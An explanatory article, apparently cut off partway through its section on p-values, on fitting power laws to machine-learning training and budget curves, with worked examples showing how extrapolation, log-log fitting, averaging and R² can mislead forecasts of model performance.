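# Fitting power laws to training curves to extrapolate model performance: what the method can and cannot support

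## What is a training curve, and what does it mean for one to follow a power law?

A training curve is a plot of a machine-learning model's performance against the amount of training it has received. Practitioners often fit a formula, commonly a power law, to the plot and extend the fitted line past the last measurement to estimate how much the model will improve.

The models are mostly neural networks, which are functions that use many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Training is a long series of small corrections to the parameters. For each correction, a program takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. The measure of error is called the loss, and lower is better. Accuracy is the share of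 predictions that are correct, so higher is better. One correction is an iteration, and one full pass over the training data is an epoch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a dataset of 1,000 examples split into batches of 50, which makes 20 iterations per epoch.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so developers hold other examples back as a validation set. Forecasts are usually about the loss or accuracy on that set. At some point in training, the validation loss may start to rise while the training loss keeps falling. Developers who see this often end the run there, which is called early stopping.

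The size of each correction depends on the learning rate, a multiplier that developers usually change during a run according to a learning-rate schedule. One popular schedule, cosine annealing, lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, from a maximum at the start to a minimum at the last planned epoch. At epoch 50, the rate in a 100-epoch run is therefore midway between its maximum and minimum, while the rate in a 50-epoch run has already reached the minimum. Kim (2024), in *HyperbolicLR*, compared two such runs on a time-series task. Their curves stayed close for about 20 epochs and then separated.

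### Three curves that people confuse

That separation is a reason to distinguish two plots that both have epochs on the horizontal axis. A training curve shows a single run at different moments, while a budget curve shows the final validation results of several runs planned for different total lengths. The value at epoch 50 of a long run can differ a good deal from the final value of a 50-epoch run, because the two models were trained with different sequences of step sizes up to that epoch. Kim fitted a power law to a budget curve with four points, from runs lasting 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs.

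A scaling law is a formula, fitted across many runs, that gives final loss from model size, amount of data or computing power. A training curve has epochs on its horizontal axis instead. Doubling the epochs shows the model the same examples twice as many times, rather than giving it new examples as doubling the data would.

Researchers use the term "learning curve" inconsistently. In a footnote to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reserve it for the amount of training data that a family of models needs to reach a given accuracy. They distinguish it from "training and validation curves", which track the iterations a model needs to learn one particular data set. The footnote does not cover the budget curve, which has the same horizontal axis as a training curve but compares separate runs, as a scaling law does. Viering and Loog (2021),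 in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, make the same distinction as the footnote and add that many researchers ignore it. In his 1958 work on the perceptron, an early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt already used "learning curve" for what Viering and Loog would call a training curve.

Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, explain that a curve over epochs and a curve over data sizes measure different things. The number of distinct examples stays fixed however many epochs training lasts, so the first curve shows how much a learner can extract from a fixed set of data, while the second shows what happens as the amount of data grows. The two curves can look identical when plotted. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, concludes that calling a learning curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningless until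 one has specified its argument, the quantity on the horizontal axis.

### The formula

A power law has the form

y = exp(A) x^B

where x is the amount of training, here in epochs, y is the validation metric, and A and B are constants that the fit has to supply. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln y = A + B ln x

This is the equation of a straight line, with ln x as the horizontal coordinate and ln y as the vertical one. Every power law is therefore a straight line when y is plotted against x on log-log axes, which space values by ratio, so that the distance from 1 to 2 epochs equals the distance from 50 to 100.

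The constant A sets the height of the line. At x = 1 the formula reduces to y = exp(A), so exp(A) is the metric the formula implies after one epoch. If the shortest run lasted 50 epochs, exp(A) is a backward extrapolation and may not resemble any measured value. A also depends on the unit of x. If each epoch has 20 iterations, counting iterations instead of epochs changes the intercept from A to A − B ln 20 for the same data.

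The exponent, B, is the slope, and changing the unit does not affect it. Doubling x changes the formula's value to exp(A)(2x)^B, which is 2^B times the old value, wherever on the curve one starts. With B = −0.5, each doubling multiplies the loss by about 0.71. B is negative for a loss that falls and positive for an accuracy that rises. In practice, exponents can be very close to zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that doubling a language model's parameter count multiplied its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

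Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive that halving a power-law loss requires multiplying the resource by 2^(1/α), where α is the absolute value of the exponent. If α is 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as much of the resource. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, it would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, assuming the law held that far.

The obvious alternative to a power law is exponential decay, y = C exp(−γx). Under exponential decay, the loss shrinks by a fixed fraction with each additional epoch, while under a power law it shrinks by a fixed fraction each time the number of epochs doubles. The other alternative is a power law with a floor, y = c + a x^−b, in which the loss approaches c but never falls below it. In the table below, all three curves start at 1.00 and reach 0.50 at epoch 4.

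| Epochs | Power law, x^−0.5 | Power law with a floor of 0.20 | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.794 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.354 | 0.384 | 0.198 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| 32 | 0.177 | 0.269 | 0.0008 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.242 | under 0.000001 |

The exponential is easy to distinguish from the two power laws by epoch 8. The power laws are much harder to tell apart at that point, because they have never differed by more than 0.03, which noise between runs could easily hide. By epoch 64, though, one is nearly double the other. On log-log axes, only the first column plots as a straight line. The second bends upward, since the first doubling of epochs multiplies its loss by 0.69 and the last by 0.90. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the excess loss, the part above the floor, is straight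 on these axes. Plotting the excess loss requires knowing the floor, which is difficult to estimate from data.

Any real loss must have a floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening at the top of their range, but noted that performance has to level off before the loss reaches zero. Their formula for training curves adds a term that depends only on model size to a term that falls with the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.76. For any one model, the first term is constant, so it acts as a kind of floor that more training cannot lower.

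### Where a power law comes from, and where it ends

In the simplest mathematical setting, gradient descent on a well-behaved bowl-shaped function, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so the error decays exponentially. Novikov shows that a power law can arise when the error is a sum of many components that each decay exponentially at a different rate. The fast components vanish early and leave mostly the slow ones, so the total falls more and more slowly. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers, the total is a power law in a slightly shifted time variable. Novikov adds that this curve becomes visibly different from an exponential only late in training and over a wide range of measurements.

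The mechanism also suggests how a power law might break. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) notes that an apparent power law may end once training has used up a finite supply of slow components. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) reports a similar break in experiments where a student model learned to match a teacher. The loss fell as training time to the power −1/3, so halving the loss took eight times as much training time. Once the student closely matched the teacher, the loss stopped following the power law.

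Hestness and colleagues describe three regions in the curve of error against dataset size. With very little data, a model can do no better than guess, and the curve is flat. With more data, the error falls as a power law, until the curve flattens again at the irreducible error. An exponent therefore describes only the range of dataset sizes over which it was measured.

### Why anyone extrapolates

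Forecasting a model's performance takes much less compute than training it. Mohr and van Rijn sort the decisions based on such forecasts into three types: whether to pay for more labelled data, when to stop training a model, and when to discard a candidate that will not catch up with the best one so far. Developers also use fitted curves to plan the number of epochs, to compare how steeply different training methods improve, and to estimate the loss of a large run from several small ones.

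Comparing two methods at one early point can mislead, because their curves may cross later. Viering and Loog cite a study in which Perlich and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with decision trees on 36 data sets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, where logistic regression did better on small samples and decision trees on large ones. A forecast of the whole curve could in principle predict a crossing that a single early comparison would miss.

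All these uses extend a line that passes close to the measured points to predict points nobody has measured. A close fit is not enough to justify this. Mohr and van Rijn, drawing on work by Gu and colleagues, distinguish the formula that best fits the observed points from the one that best predicts a distant point, and the two are not always the same. Even with the right formula, a small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the forecast the further it extends. If the exponent is off by 0.05, a forecast from the end of the data is off by about 12 per cent at ten times the training length and 26 per cent at a hundred times.

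### The early history of fitted curves

Learning curves predate computers. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus described how many repetitions a person needs to memorize increasingly long strings of meaningless syllables. Novikov recounts that in 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that every doubling of cumulative aircraft output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction, which means that labour per aircraft followed a power law in cumulative output.

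In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories made the fitted curve a planning tool for neural networks. They assumed that as the number of training examples l grows, the error on new examples falls towards a value a, as a + b/l^α, while the error on the training examples rises towards the same value, as a − b/l^α. Adding the two errors gives the constant 2a. Subtracting them cancels a and leaves 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on log-log axes. Fitting a straight line to the sum and another to the difference therefore gives a, b and α without having to guess a first.

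They then applied the method to a real decision. They had a new network for reading handwritten digits and a database of 60,000 patterns, and training on all of it would take three weeks. After training on 12,000 patterns, it was clear that the new network would beat the old one, but not by how much. From three measurements, they predicted that its test error after training on the full database would be less than half the old network's. When they ran the full training, the measured error agreed well with the prediction. This is good evidence because the prediction was checked against a later result, but it is only one prediction, over a fivefold increase in data.

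Later comparisons with other formulas gave mixed results. Viering and Loog's review lists fourteen formulas that researchers have tried. Frey and Fisher, working with decision trees, found that the power law fitted best on 12 of 14 data sets. In a larger study covered by the review, at least one formula fitted well on 86 of 121 data sets. An exponential with a floor had the lowest error on 64, and a power law with a floor had the lowest on 13. That study measured only the fit to points already observed, so it is weak evidence of how well the formulas forecast.

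Researchers found power laws again in deep learning, on a much larger scale. Hestness and colleagues found them in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theory had mostly suggested −0.5 or −1. Kaplan and colleagues extended the pattern to model size and computing power. According to the short history in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), they also gave "scaling laws" their name.

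Viering and Loog objected that Hestness and colleagues had not tried any competing formula or analysed the goodness of fit, and they made similar remarks about Kaplan and colleagues. On the evidence available in 2021, they considered the power law no more than "a good candidate learning curve model". That judgement applies to curves over the amount of training data. Their review excludes training curves, so even this limited endorsement does not extend to power laws fitted over epochs.

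## How is y = exp(A) x^B fitted to validation results?

The usual way to fit a power law is to take the logarithm of both quantities and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Kim calls the procedure "power regression", and the published statistics match a straight-line fit to four points. In 17 of Kim's 18 fits, the p-value (how easily chance could produce such a slope) equals 1 − √R² to within rounding, where R² measures how closely the points follow the line. For a straight-line fit, that relation holds only with exactly four points. Kim trained each model five times at each length, with different random seeds (starting numbers for the computer's random choices), so the fits evidently used one combined value per length rather than all twenty results.

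### The steps

Write u for ln x and v for ln y, with ū and v̄ for their averages over the n points. The slope and intercept of the least-squares line are

B = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / Σ(u − ū)²

A = v̄ − B ū

The numerator of B measures how the two logarithms vary together, and the denominator measures how much the logarithms of the training lengths vary. The formula for A makes the line pass through the point whose coordinates are the averages of the two logarithms.

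Each point then has a residual, its vertical distance from the line:

e = v − (A + B u)

Because e is a difference between logarithms, it is close to a proportional miss. A residual of 0.01 means that the measured loss is about 1 per cent above the fitted one. The typical size of the residuals is

s = √(Σe² / (n − 2))

The divisor is n − 2 because two of the n pieces of information have gone into choosing A and B. The standard error of B, an estimate of how much the slope would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment, is

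SE(B) = s / √Σ(u − ū)²

To forecast the metric at a new training length x₀, one reads the line at u₀ = ln x₀ and puts a prediction interval around it, a range meant to contain a new result with a stated probability if the fitted model is right:

A + B u₀ ± t s √(1 + 1/n + (u₀ − ū)² / Σ(u − ū)²)

The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of a new result, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. This term grows with the square of the distance from the data, measured on the log axis. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table. For a 95 per cent interval, it is 4.30 with four points and approaches 1.96 as the number of points grows. Finally, applying exp to the forecast and to both ends of the interval returns them to the original units.

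### A worked example

Suppose the true loss after x epochs is y = 0.10 + 1.6 x^−0.5, a noiseless power law with a floor of 0.10. An analyst who does not know this formula fits the plain power law, y = exp(A) x^B, using only the final losses of four runs at the lengths Kim used.

| Epochs | Loss | ln x | ln y | Fitted loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.326 | 3.912 | −1.120 | 0.325 | +0.0048 |
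| 100 | 0.260 | 4.605 | −1.347 | 0.262 | −0.0084 |
| 150 | 0.231 | 5.011 | −1.467 | 0.231 | −0.0031 |
| 200 | 0.213 | 5.298 | −1.546 | 0.212 | +0.0067 |

The averages are ū = 4.7065 and v̄ = −1.3700. The sum of products is −0.3345 and the sum of squares is 1.0842, so B = −0.3345 / 1.0842 = −0.308. The intercept is A = −1.3700 + 0.3085 × 4.7065 = 0.082, so the fitted formula is y = 1.085 x^−0.308. The squared residuals add up to 0.000148, so s is 0.0086 and the standard error of B is 0.0083. R² is 0.9986 and the p-value is 0.0007. The fit is excellent by the usual standards, and every fitted loss is within 1 per cent of the observed loss.

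| Epochs | Forecast | 95% interval | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.171 | 0.161 to 0.182 | 0.180 |
| 800 | 0.138 | 0.127 to 0.150 | 0.157 |
| 2,000 | 0.104 | 0.093 to 0.116 | 0.136 |
| 20,000 | 0.051 | 0.042 to 0.062 | 0.111 |

The true loss is inside the interval, near its upper end, at twice the longest training length, but outside it at four times that length. From about epoch 2,275 onward, the fitted line lies below 0.10, a loss that the true curve never reaches.

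The interval fails because its formula treats the residuals as random scatter around a straight line, but here they all come from the bend in the true curve. The fitted line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as expected when the true curve bends upward. This pattern only hints at a bend, though, because chance alone could easily produce it with four points.

The fitted B is a compromise between the slopes within the data, so it does not correspond to any fixed property of this curve either. On log-log axes, the true curve's slope is −0.47 at epoch 1, −0.35 at epoch 50, −0.27 at epoch 200 and −0.13 at epoch 2,000. The 95 per cent interval for B, −0.344 to −0.273, covers most of the slopes between epochs 50 and 200 but not the slope at epoch 2,000.

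### What fitting in logs assumes about errors

Real results scatter, and a log-log fit makes an assumption about how. Xiao, White and colleagues (2011), in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, set out the two standard possibilities. In the notation used here, they are

y = exp(A) x^B · e^ε (multiplicative error)

y = exp(A) x^B + ε (additive error)

where ε is a random number with a normal distribution, the bell curve, and the same spread at every x. Under multiplicative error, a typical miss might be 5 per cent of the loss, whether the loss is large or small. Under additive error, it might be 0.01 everywhere, which is a small fraction of a loss of 0.3 and half of a loss of 0.02. Least squares on the logarithms suits the first case. For the second, the matching method is direct nonlinear least squares, which chooses A and B to minimize the squared misses in the original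 units.

The two methods weight the points differently. In a log fit, a 1 per cent error counts the same at every point. In a direct fit, its weight is roughly proportional to the square of the loss, so in the worked example a 1 per cent error at epoch 50 counts 2.3 times as much as one at epoch 200. The imbalance can be much larger. Kim's steepest fit, for a network that forecasts time series, has an exponent of −2.87, so the fitted loss at 50 epochs is about 54 times the loss at 200. A direct fit to such results would weight a 1 per cent error at 50 epochs about 2,900 times as heavily as one at 200, and the longest runs would barely affect the fit. The choice of method hardly matters for Kim's image classifier, because its accuracy changes by only about 2 per cent over the same range.

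A direct fit also has no closed formula, so a program has to start from a guess and improve it step by step. For a two-constant power law, the log fit provides a convenient starting guess. With more constants, the search gets harder. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) fitted a five-constant law to several collections of training runs. On their own runs, starting from a full grid of 4,500 guesses often produced the law furthest from the published one. They take this as a sign of many local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve but are not the best available.

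Xiao and colleagues compared the log fit and the direct fit on 471 published data sets in which biologists had reported power laws, such as the relation between an animal's size and its metabolic rate. For each data set, they simulated new data with a known exponent, first with multiplicative error and then with additive error. The log fit estimated the exponent better in 427 of the 471 cases with multiplicative error. With additive error, only 239 cases gave valid simulations, and the direct fit did better in 238 of them. When the method did not match the type of error, some 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true exponent only about 20 per cent of the time.

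They then checked which kind of error better described real data sets. Multiplicative error was better for 68.6 per cent of them and additive error for 16.6 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. The choice can affect whether data support a theory. For mammals, theory predicts that metabolic rate rises as body mass to the power 0.75. A log fit gives an exponent of 0.74, but a direct fit to the same data gives 0.91, which led two researchers to reject the theory. Xiao and colleagues found that the data strongly favoured multiplicative error, which supports the log fit's exponent of 0.74.

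Mascaro, Litton and colleagues (2011), in *Minimizing bias in biomass allometry*, give a similar warning from forestry. Most statistical software assumes additive error by default when it fits a curve directly, and they found that this default could bias biomass estimates for young forests by up to 100 per cent.

In machine learning, by contrast, Li and colleagues write that taking logs is "generally not advised" because it changes the distribution of errors and exaggerates the errors at small values, though they also found the practice very common. Both positions can be right, because taking logs suits multiplicative noise but gives small values too much influence when the noise is additive. The choice therefore depends on how training results scatter.

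Some of that scatter may fit neither description. Kim measured accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, so the measured error rate depends partly on which images are in the set. This sampling error is typically about 0.3 percentage points when a model's true error rate is 10 per cent, and 0.1 points when it is 1 per cent, which is 3 per cent and 10 per cent of the true rate respectively. Sampling error therefore shrinks as the error rate falls, but more slowly than the rate itself, which places it between the two noise models. Differences between seeds add further scatter, which may behave differently.

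Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing a method by using a score called AICc to compare how probable the data are under each kind of error. If neither method scores clearly better, they advise averaging the two fits. AICc includes a correction for small samples. With three constants to estimate (A, B and the size of the errors), this correction divides by n − 4, which is zero for a budget curve with four points. The correction is the same for both models, so an analyst could drop it and compare the raw probabilities, but four residuals give very little evidence of whether scatter grows with the loss. Repeated runs are more useful. With five seeds at each training length, an analyst can check whether the spread between seeds shrinks in proportion to the loss or stays the same.

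Fitting the power law directly instead of through logs does not correct a wrong formula. In the worked example, a direct fit gives an exponent of about −0.311 and forecasts a loss of 0.103 at 2,000 epochs, almost the same as the log fit's forecast and well below the true 0.136. *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression* (Packard, 2014) describes the log method as always producing a power function with two parameters. Neither parameter can represent a floor in the loss, however the analyst weights the points.

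### Why exp of the mean log is not the mean loss

The fitted line estimates the average of ln y at each training length, so applying exp to it estimates the geometric mean of y. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the values differ. If two runs end with losses of 0.1 and 0.4, their ordinary mean is 0.25 and their geometric mean is 0.20.

Under multiplicative error with a normal ε, the back-transformed line is the median result, so half of new runs should land above it and half below. The mean is higher by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of ε, and s is its estimate from the data. Xiao and colleagues note that the estimated exponent is unbiased in this case, so the bias affects only predictions in the original units. They advise correcting for it.

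The size of the correction depends only on the scatter. In the worked example s is 0.0086 and the factor is 1.00004, which is negligible. With σ = 0.3, so that results commonly fall 30 per cent above or below the line, the factor is 1.046, and with σ = 0.5 it is 1.13. The uncorrected forecast underestimates the mean, so it is too optimistic for a loss and too pessimistic for an accuracy. It does estimate the median, which may be enough for someone planning a single run. The ends of the prediction interval need no correction, because exp preserves the order of values.

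### Choices that move the exponent

Before fitting the curve, the analyst chooses which results to include. Several of these choices change B, and they matter most when the underlying curve is not quite straight on log-log axes. Only 28 of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey describe their curve-fitting method.

The fitted exponent B depends on the metric. Kim used accuracy for the image classifier because label smoothing, a training technique that softens the correct answers, affects the loss. Suppose that accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent when training lasts four times as long. Fitting a power law to accuracy gives B = 0.016, while fitting one to the error rate, which falls from 10 to 8 per cent, gives B = −0.16. Accuracy and error rate cannot both follow power laws, since one is 1 minus the other.

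The fit also depends on whether it includes early epochs. Many runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, and even without one the first epochs often follow a different pattern from the rest. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied models that learn by trial and reward, mostly in video games. Their power law held only after an initial transient, and they examined how the exponents varied with the period of training used for the fit. Discarding a transient is reasonable, but the choice of cut-off affects B. In the worked example, a log fit to every epoch from 1 to 200 gives B = −0.36, while a fit to the four results starting at epoch 50 gives −0.31.

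Li and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the final results of each run alone, to all the intermediate results as well, and to the intermediate results without the first 10, 20 or 50 per cent of training. Including intermediate results sometimes made the fit more stable, but the effect was unreliable and depended on the other choices. An analyst who tries several cut-offs for early training and reports the one that gives the straightest line makes the fit look better than it is.

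Evenly spaced epochs create a less visible problem, because they crowd towards the right of a log axis. When the loss is recorded at every epoch from 1 to 200, the second hundred epochs supply half the points but cover 13 per cent of the axis's width, while the first ten supply 5 per cent of the points and cover 43 per cent. The late part of the curve therefore has more influence on the fit than it would if the points were evenly spaced on the log axis. On the worked example's curve, a dense set of points spaced that way from 1 to 200 gives a slope of −0.40 instead of −0.36.

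In a budget curve with only four points, the same spacing leaves the shortest run isolated at the left, so it strongly affects the slope. In the worked example, raising the loss at 50 epochs by 5 per cent changes B from −0.308 to −0.344 and lowers the forecast at 2,000 epochs from 0.104 to 0.095, so a worse short run improves the long-range forecast. The same error at 100 epochs changes B only to −0.313. Training lengths in a constant ratio, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200 epochs, would spread the points evenly on the log scale and widen the range, with fewer total epochs than Kim's four lengths.

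Smoothing replaces each recorded value with an average of its neighbours to remove jitter. Where the curve is steep, it also shifts the values. A running average over the latest ten epochs raises the worked example's loss by 49 per cent at epoch 10 but by only 0.6 per cent at epoch 200, which steepens the fitted line and so makes B more negative. Neighbouring smoothed values also share most of their data, so they are no longer independent. The standard error formula treats them as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

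An analyst with several seeds can fit either the log of the mean loss or the mean of the log losses, which is the log of the geometric mean. If the proportional spread between seeds is the same at every length, the two differ by a constant, so the choice affects A but not B. Often the spread varies with length. If short runs are more erratic, for example, the standard deviation of ln y between seeds might fall from 0.5 at 50 epochs to 0.1 at 200. With many seeds and normally distributed logs, averaging the losses first would then make the slope between those two lengths about 0.09 steeper than averaging the logs, although no individual run improves any faster. Fitting each seed separately avoids this choice and shows how much B varies. Hilton and colleagues report separate fits for three of their games, alongside the fits to the averaged curves.

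### How averaging can create a power law

Averaging can also change the kind of curve. Psychologists learned this from the law of practice, the rule that people perform a task faster the more they repeat it, with large gains at first and small ones later. Early researchers favoured a power law. *Refining the Law of Practice*, by Evans, Brown and colleagues, says later work showed that this was an artefact of averaging over participants whose individual curves were better described by an exponential. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) among those who dispute the power function because they hold that individuals' curves are exponential.

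For example, two training runs might both have losses that decay exponentially towards zero. Every 50 epochs, the fast run's loss falls by 80% and the slow run's loss falls by 10%.

| Epochs | Fast run | Slow run | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.810 | 0.425 | 0.180 |
| 150 | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0.369 | 0.076 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.656 | 0.329 | 0.032 |

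A power law fitted to the ordinary mean has an exponent of −0.37 and an R² of 0.9998, while an exponential fitted to the same four numbers has an R² of only 0.96. The power law fits much better, yet neither run follows one. The mean falls more slowly once the fast run has almost no loss left, like the sum of exponentials that Novikov describes within a single network. The fit in the earlier example was too optimistic, but this one is far too pessimistic. At 2,000 epochs it forecasts a mean loss of 0.141, about 19 times the true 0.0074.

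The geometric mean avoids this problem because it averages the logarithms of the losses. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line in x, and the average of straight lines is also a straight line, so the geometric mean of exponential curves is itself exponential. The artefact also appears only when the losses fall at very different rates. If the two losses fell to 0.7 and 0.8 of their values every 50 epochs, an exponential would fit their ordinary mean with an R² above 0.9999, compared with only 0.96 for a power law.

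The components in Novikov's sum belong to one model and add up to that model's error, whereas a total over separate runs does not describe any one of them. Runs that differ only in their random seed may improve at similar rates, in which case averaging them does little harm. Averaging over different tasks, architectures or learning rates is much more likely to mislead.

The fact that the average misleads does not prove that the individual curves are exponential. Both candidate laws assume that improvement slows steadily from the start, but some people's practice curves clearly don't follow that pattern. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans and colleagues compared a wider set of laws, using a method that allowed for differences between people and for how flexible each law was. Their results supported a delayed exponential in a clear majority of the tasks.

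## What do R² and the p-value show?

Kim printed an R² and a p-value beside each fitted exponent and took them as signs of how predictable a model's improvement is. Neither tests whether the fitted line continues past the longest run.

### The HyperbolicLR study

Kim designed two learning-rate schedules for developers to tune on short runs and reuse on longer ones. HyperbolicLR lowers the rate along part of a hyperbola, and ExpHyperbolicLR applies the same curve to the logarithm of the rate. Kim compared them with a constant rate and three established schedules: PolynomialLR, CosineAnnealingLR and ExponentialLR, which multiplies the rate by a fixed factor after every epoch.

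The study used four networks. SimpleCNN sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. LSTM Seq2Seq reads 100 time steps of a damped oscillation and predicts the next 20. DeepONet and TraONet both learn to integrate. They take the values of a function at 100 points and output its integral from 0 up to a chosen point. Kim designed TraONet by adding parts of the transformer architecture to DeepONet.

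Kim did all the tuning at 50 epochs. A grid search set the network sizes, and then 25 trials of an automatic search on each pairing of network and schedule set the initial learning rate and other schedule settings. Keeping those settings fixed, Kim trained every pairing for 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs, with five seeds, and fitted the power law to each four-point budget curve except those for DeepONet. The metric was accuracy for SimpleCNN, where a positive B means improvement, and loss for the other two fitted networks, where a negative B means improvement.

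| Network | Schedule | B | R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Constant rate | 0.0102 | 0.9139 | 0.0440 |
| SimpleCNN | PolynomialLR | 0.0160 | 0.9639 | 0.0182 |
| SimpleCNN | CosineAnnealingLR | 0.0134 | 0.9543 | 0.0231 |
| SimpleCNN | ExponentialLR | 0.0161 | 0.9467 | 0.0270 |
| SimpleCNN | HyperbolicLR | 0.0167 | 0.9949 | 0.0026 |
| SimpleCNN | ExpHyperbolicLR | 0.0137 | 0.9990 | 0.0008 |
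| LSTM Seq2Seq | Constant rate | 0.4879 | 0.4688 | 0.3153 |
| LSTM Seq2Seq | PolynomialLR | −0.8070 | 0.2782 | 0.4726 |
| LSTM Seq2Seq | CosineAnnealingLR | −0.9662 | 0.8342 | 0.0867 |
| LSTM Seq2Seq | ExponentialLR | −0.4982 | 0.8882 | 0.0576 |
| LSTM Seq2Seq | HyperbolicLR | −2.8715 | 0.9799 | 0.0101 |
| LSTM Seq2Seq | ExpHyperbolicLR | −1.3431 | 0.9493 | 0.0257 |
| TraONet | Constant rate | −1.0576 | 0.8344 | 0.0865 |
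| TraONet | PolynomialLR | −1.4159 | 0.9877 | 0.0062 |
| TraONet | CosineAnnealingLR | −1.5561 | 0.9789 | 0.0106 |
| TraONet | ExponentialLR | −0.8229 | 0.9601 | 0.0202 |
| TraONet | HyperbolicLR | −2.2630 | 0.9878 | 0.0061 |
| TraONet | ExpHyperbolicLR | −1.6585 | 0.9983 | 0.0008 |

The two new schedules have the highest R² and the lowest p-values on all three networks, which Kim interpreted as "the most consistent and predictable performance improvements". HyperbolicLR also has the largest exponent in absolute value on each network, which Kim interpreted as the steepest rate of improvement. Some margins are tiny, such as on TraONet, where HyperbolicLR's R² exceeds PolynomialLR's by 0.0001.

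Kim backed the claim of consistency with two other measures, one of which is the smoothed gap between the training curves of runs with different planned lengths. Among the four schedules that depend on the planned length, ExpHyperbolicLR had the smallest gap on all three networks, followed by HyperbolicLR. This supports, without relying on a power law, the claim that a short run under these two schedules resembles the start of a long one.

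The other is the average percentage improvement per 50 additional epochs. It can indicate a different direction of change from B. PolynomialLR's average on the LSTM is −14.2 per cent, a deterioration, although its B of −0.81 indicates a falling loss. Percentages give rises more weight than falls. If a loss halves and then doubles, it returns to its starting value, but its average improvement is −25 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes are equal in size and cancel.

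### What R² measures

In a log-log fit,

R² = 1 − Σe² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v is ln y, v̄ is its average and e is a point's residual. R² is the share of the variation in ln y that the line accounts for. It also equals r², the square of the correlation between ln x and ln y.

R² can be high because the residuals are small or because y changed a great deal. The LSTM results show how much this matters. The standard error of B follows from the printed numbers:

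SE(B) = |B| √((1 − R²) / ((n − 2) R²))

Multiplying it by √Σ(u − ū)², which is 1.041 for Kim's four training lengths, gives s, the typical size of a residual. The next table shows s as a factor, exp(s). A factor of 1.35 means that a result typically lies about 35 per cent above the line or about 26 per cent below it. The last column applies the prediction interval from the previous section to a training length of 400 epochs.

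| Schedule on the LSTM | R² | Typical miss, as a factor | 95% interval for B | 95% forecast range at 400 epochs, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.469 | 1.47 | −1.1 to 2.1 | 15 |
| PolynomialLR | 0.278 | 2.60 | −4.8 to 3.1 | 950 |
| CosineAnnealingLR | 0.834 | 1.37 | −2.3 to 0.3 | 9.7 |
| ExponentialLR | 0.888 | 1.14 | −1.04 to 0.04 | 2.5 |
| HyperbolicLR | 0.980 | 1.35 | −4.1 to −1.6 | 8.8 |
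| ExpHyperbolicLR | 0.949 | 1.26 | −2.3 to −0.4 | 5.1 |

HyperbolicLR has the highest R², but ExponentialLR's results lie much closer to their fitted line. Even if the power law is right, HyperbolicLR's loss at 400 epochs could differ from the forecast by a factor of almost nine, while ExponentialLR's should be within a factor of 2.5. HyperbolicLR's R² is higher because its loss fell much further. With the same scatter but ExponentialLR's gentler slope, HyperbolicLR's R² would have been 0.59.

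On TraONet, HyperbolicLR has the second-highest R² of the six schedules but the second-largest scatter. Kim's reading is better supported for ExpHyperbolicLR, which has the smallest scatter on TraONet and on SimpleCNN. SimpleCNN with a constant learning rate is the opposite of the LSTM case. Its R² is only 0.914, but the typical miss is about 0.2 per cent because the accuracy barely changed. R² therefore doesn't measure how far off a forecast might be, and comparing R² between schedules partly repeats the comparison of their slopes.

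Nguyen (2022), in *In Search of Best Learning Curve Model*, raises another objection to using R² to choose between formulas, which is that R² assumes a linear model and so is invalid for most learning-curve formulas. A plain power law is linear in logs, so this does not rule out Kim's R², but the objection applies once an analyst adds a floor. Nguyen instead judged sixteen formulas by how well they extrapolated curves of performance against data size. On classification tasks, a power law with four constants had the best average rank. But the last-value baseline, which forecasts that performance will stay at its latest observed value, had the lowest average error, 0.204 against 0.259 for that power law, because a few of the fitted curves were badly wrong.

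### What the p-value tests

The p-value comes from a test of the null hypothesis that B = 0, meaning that ln y has no linear trend in ln x. The test divides the slope by its standard error,

t = B / SE(B)

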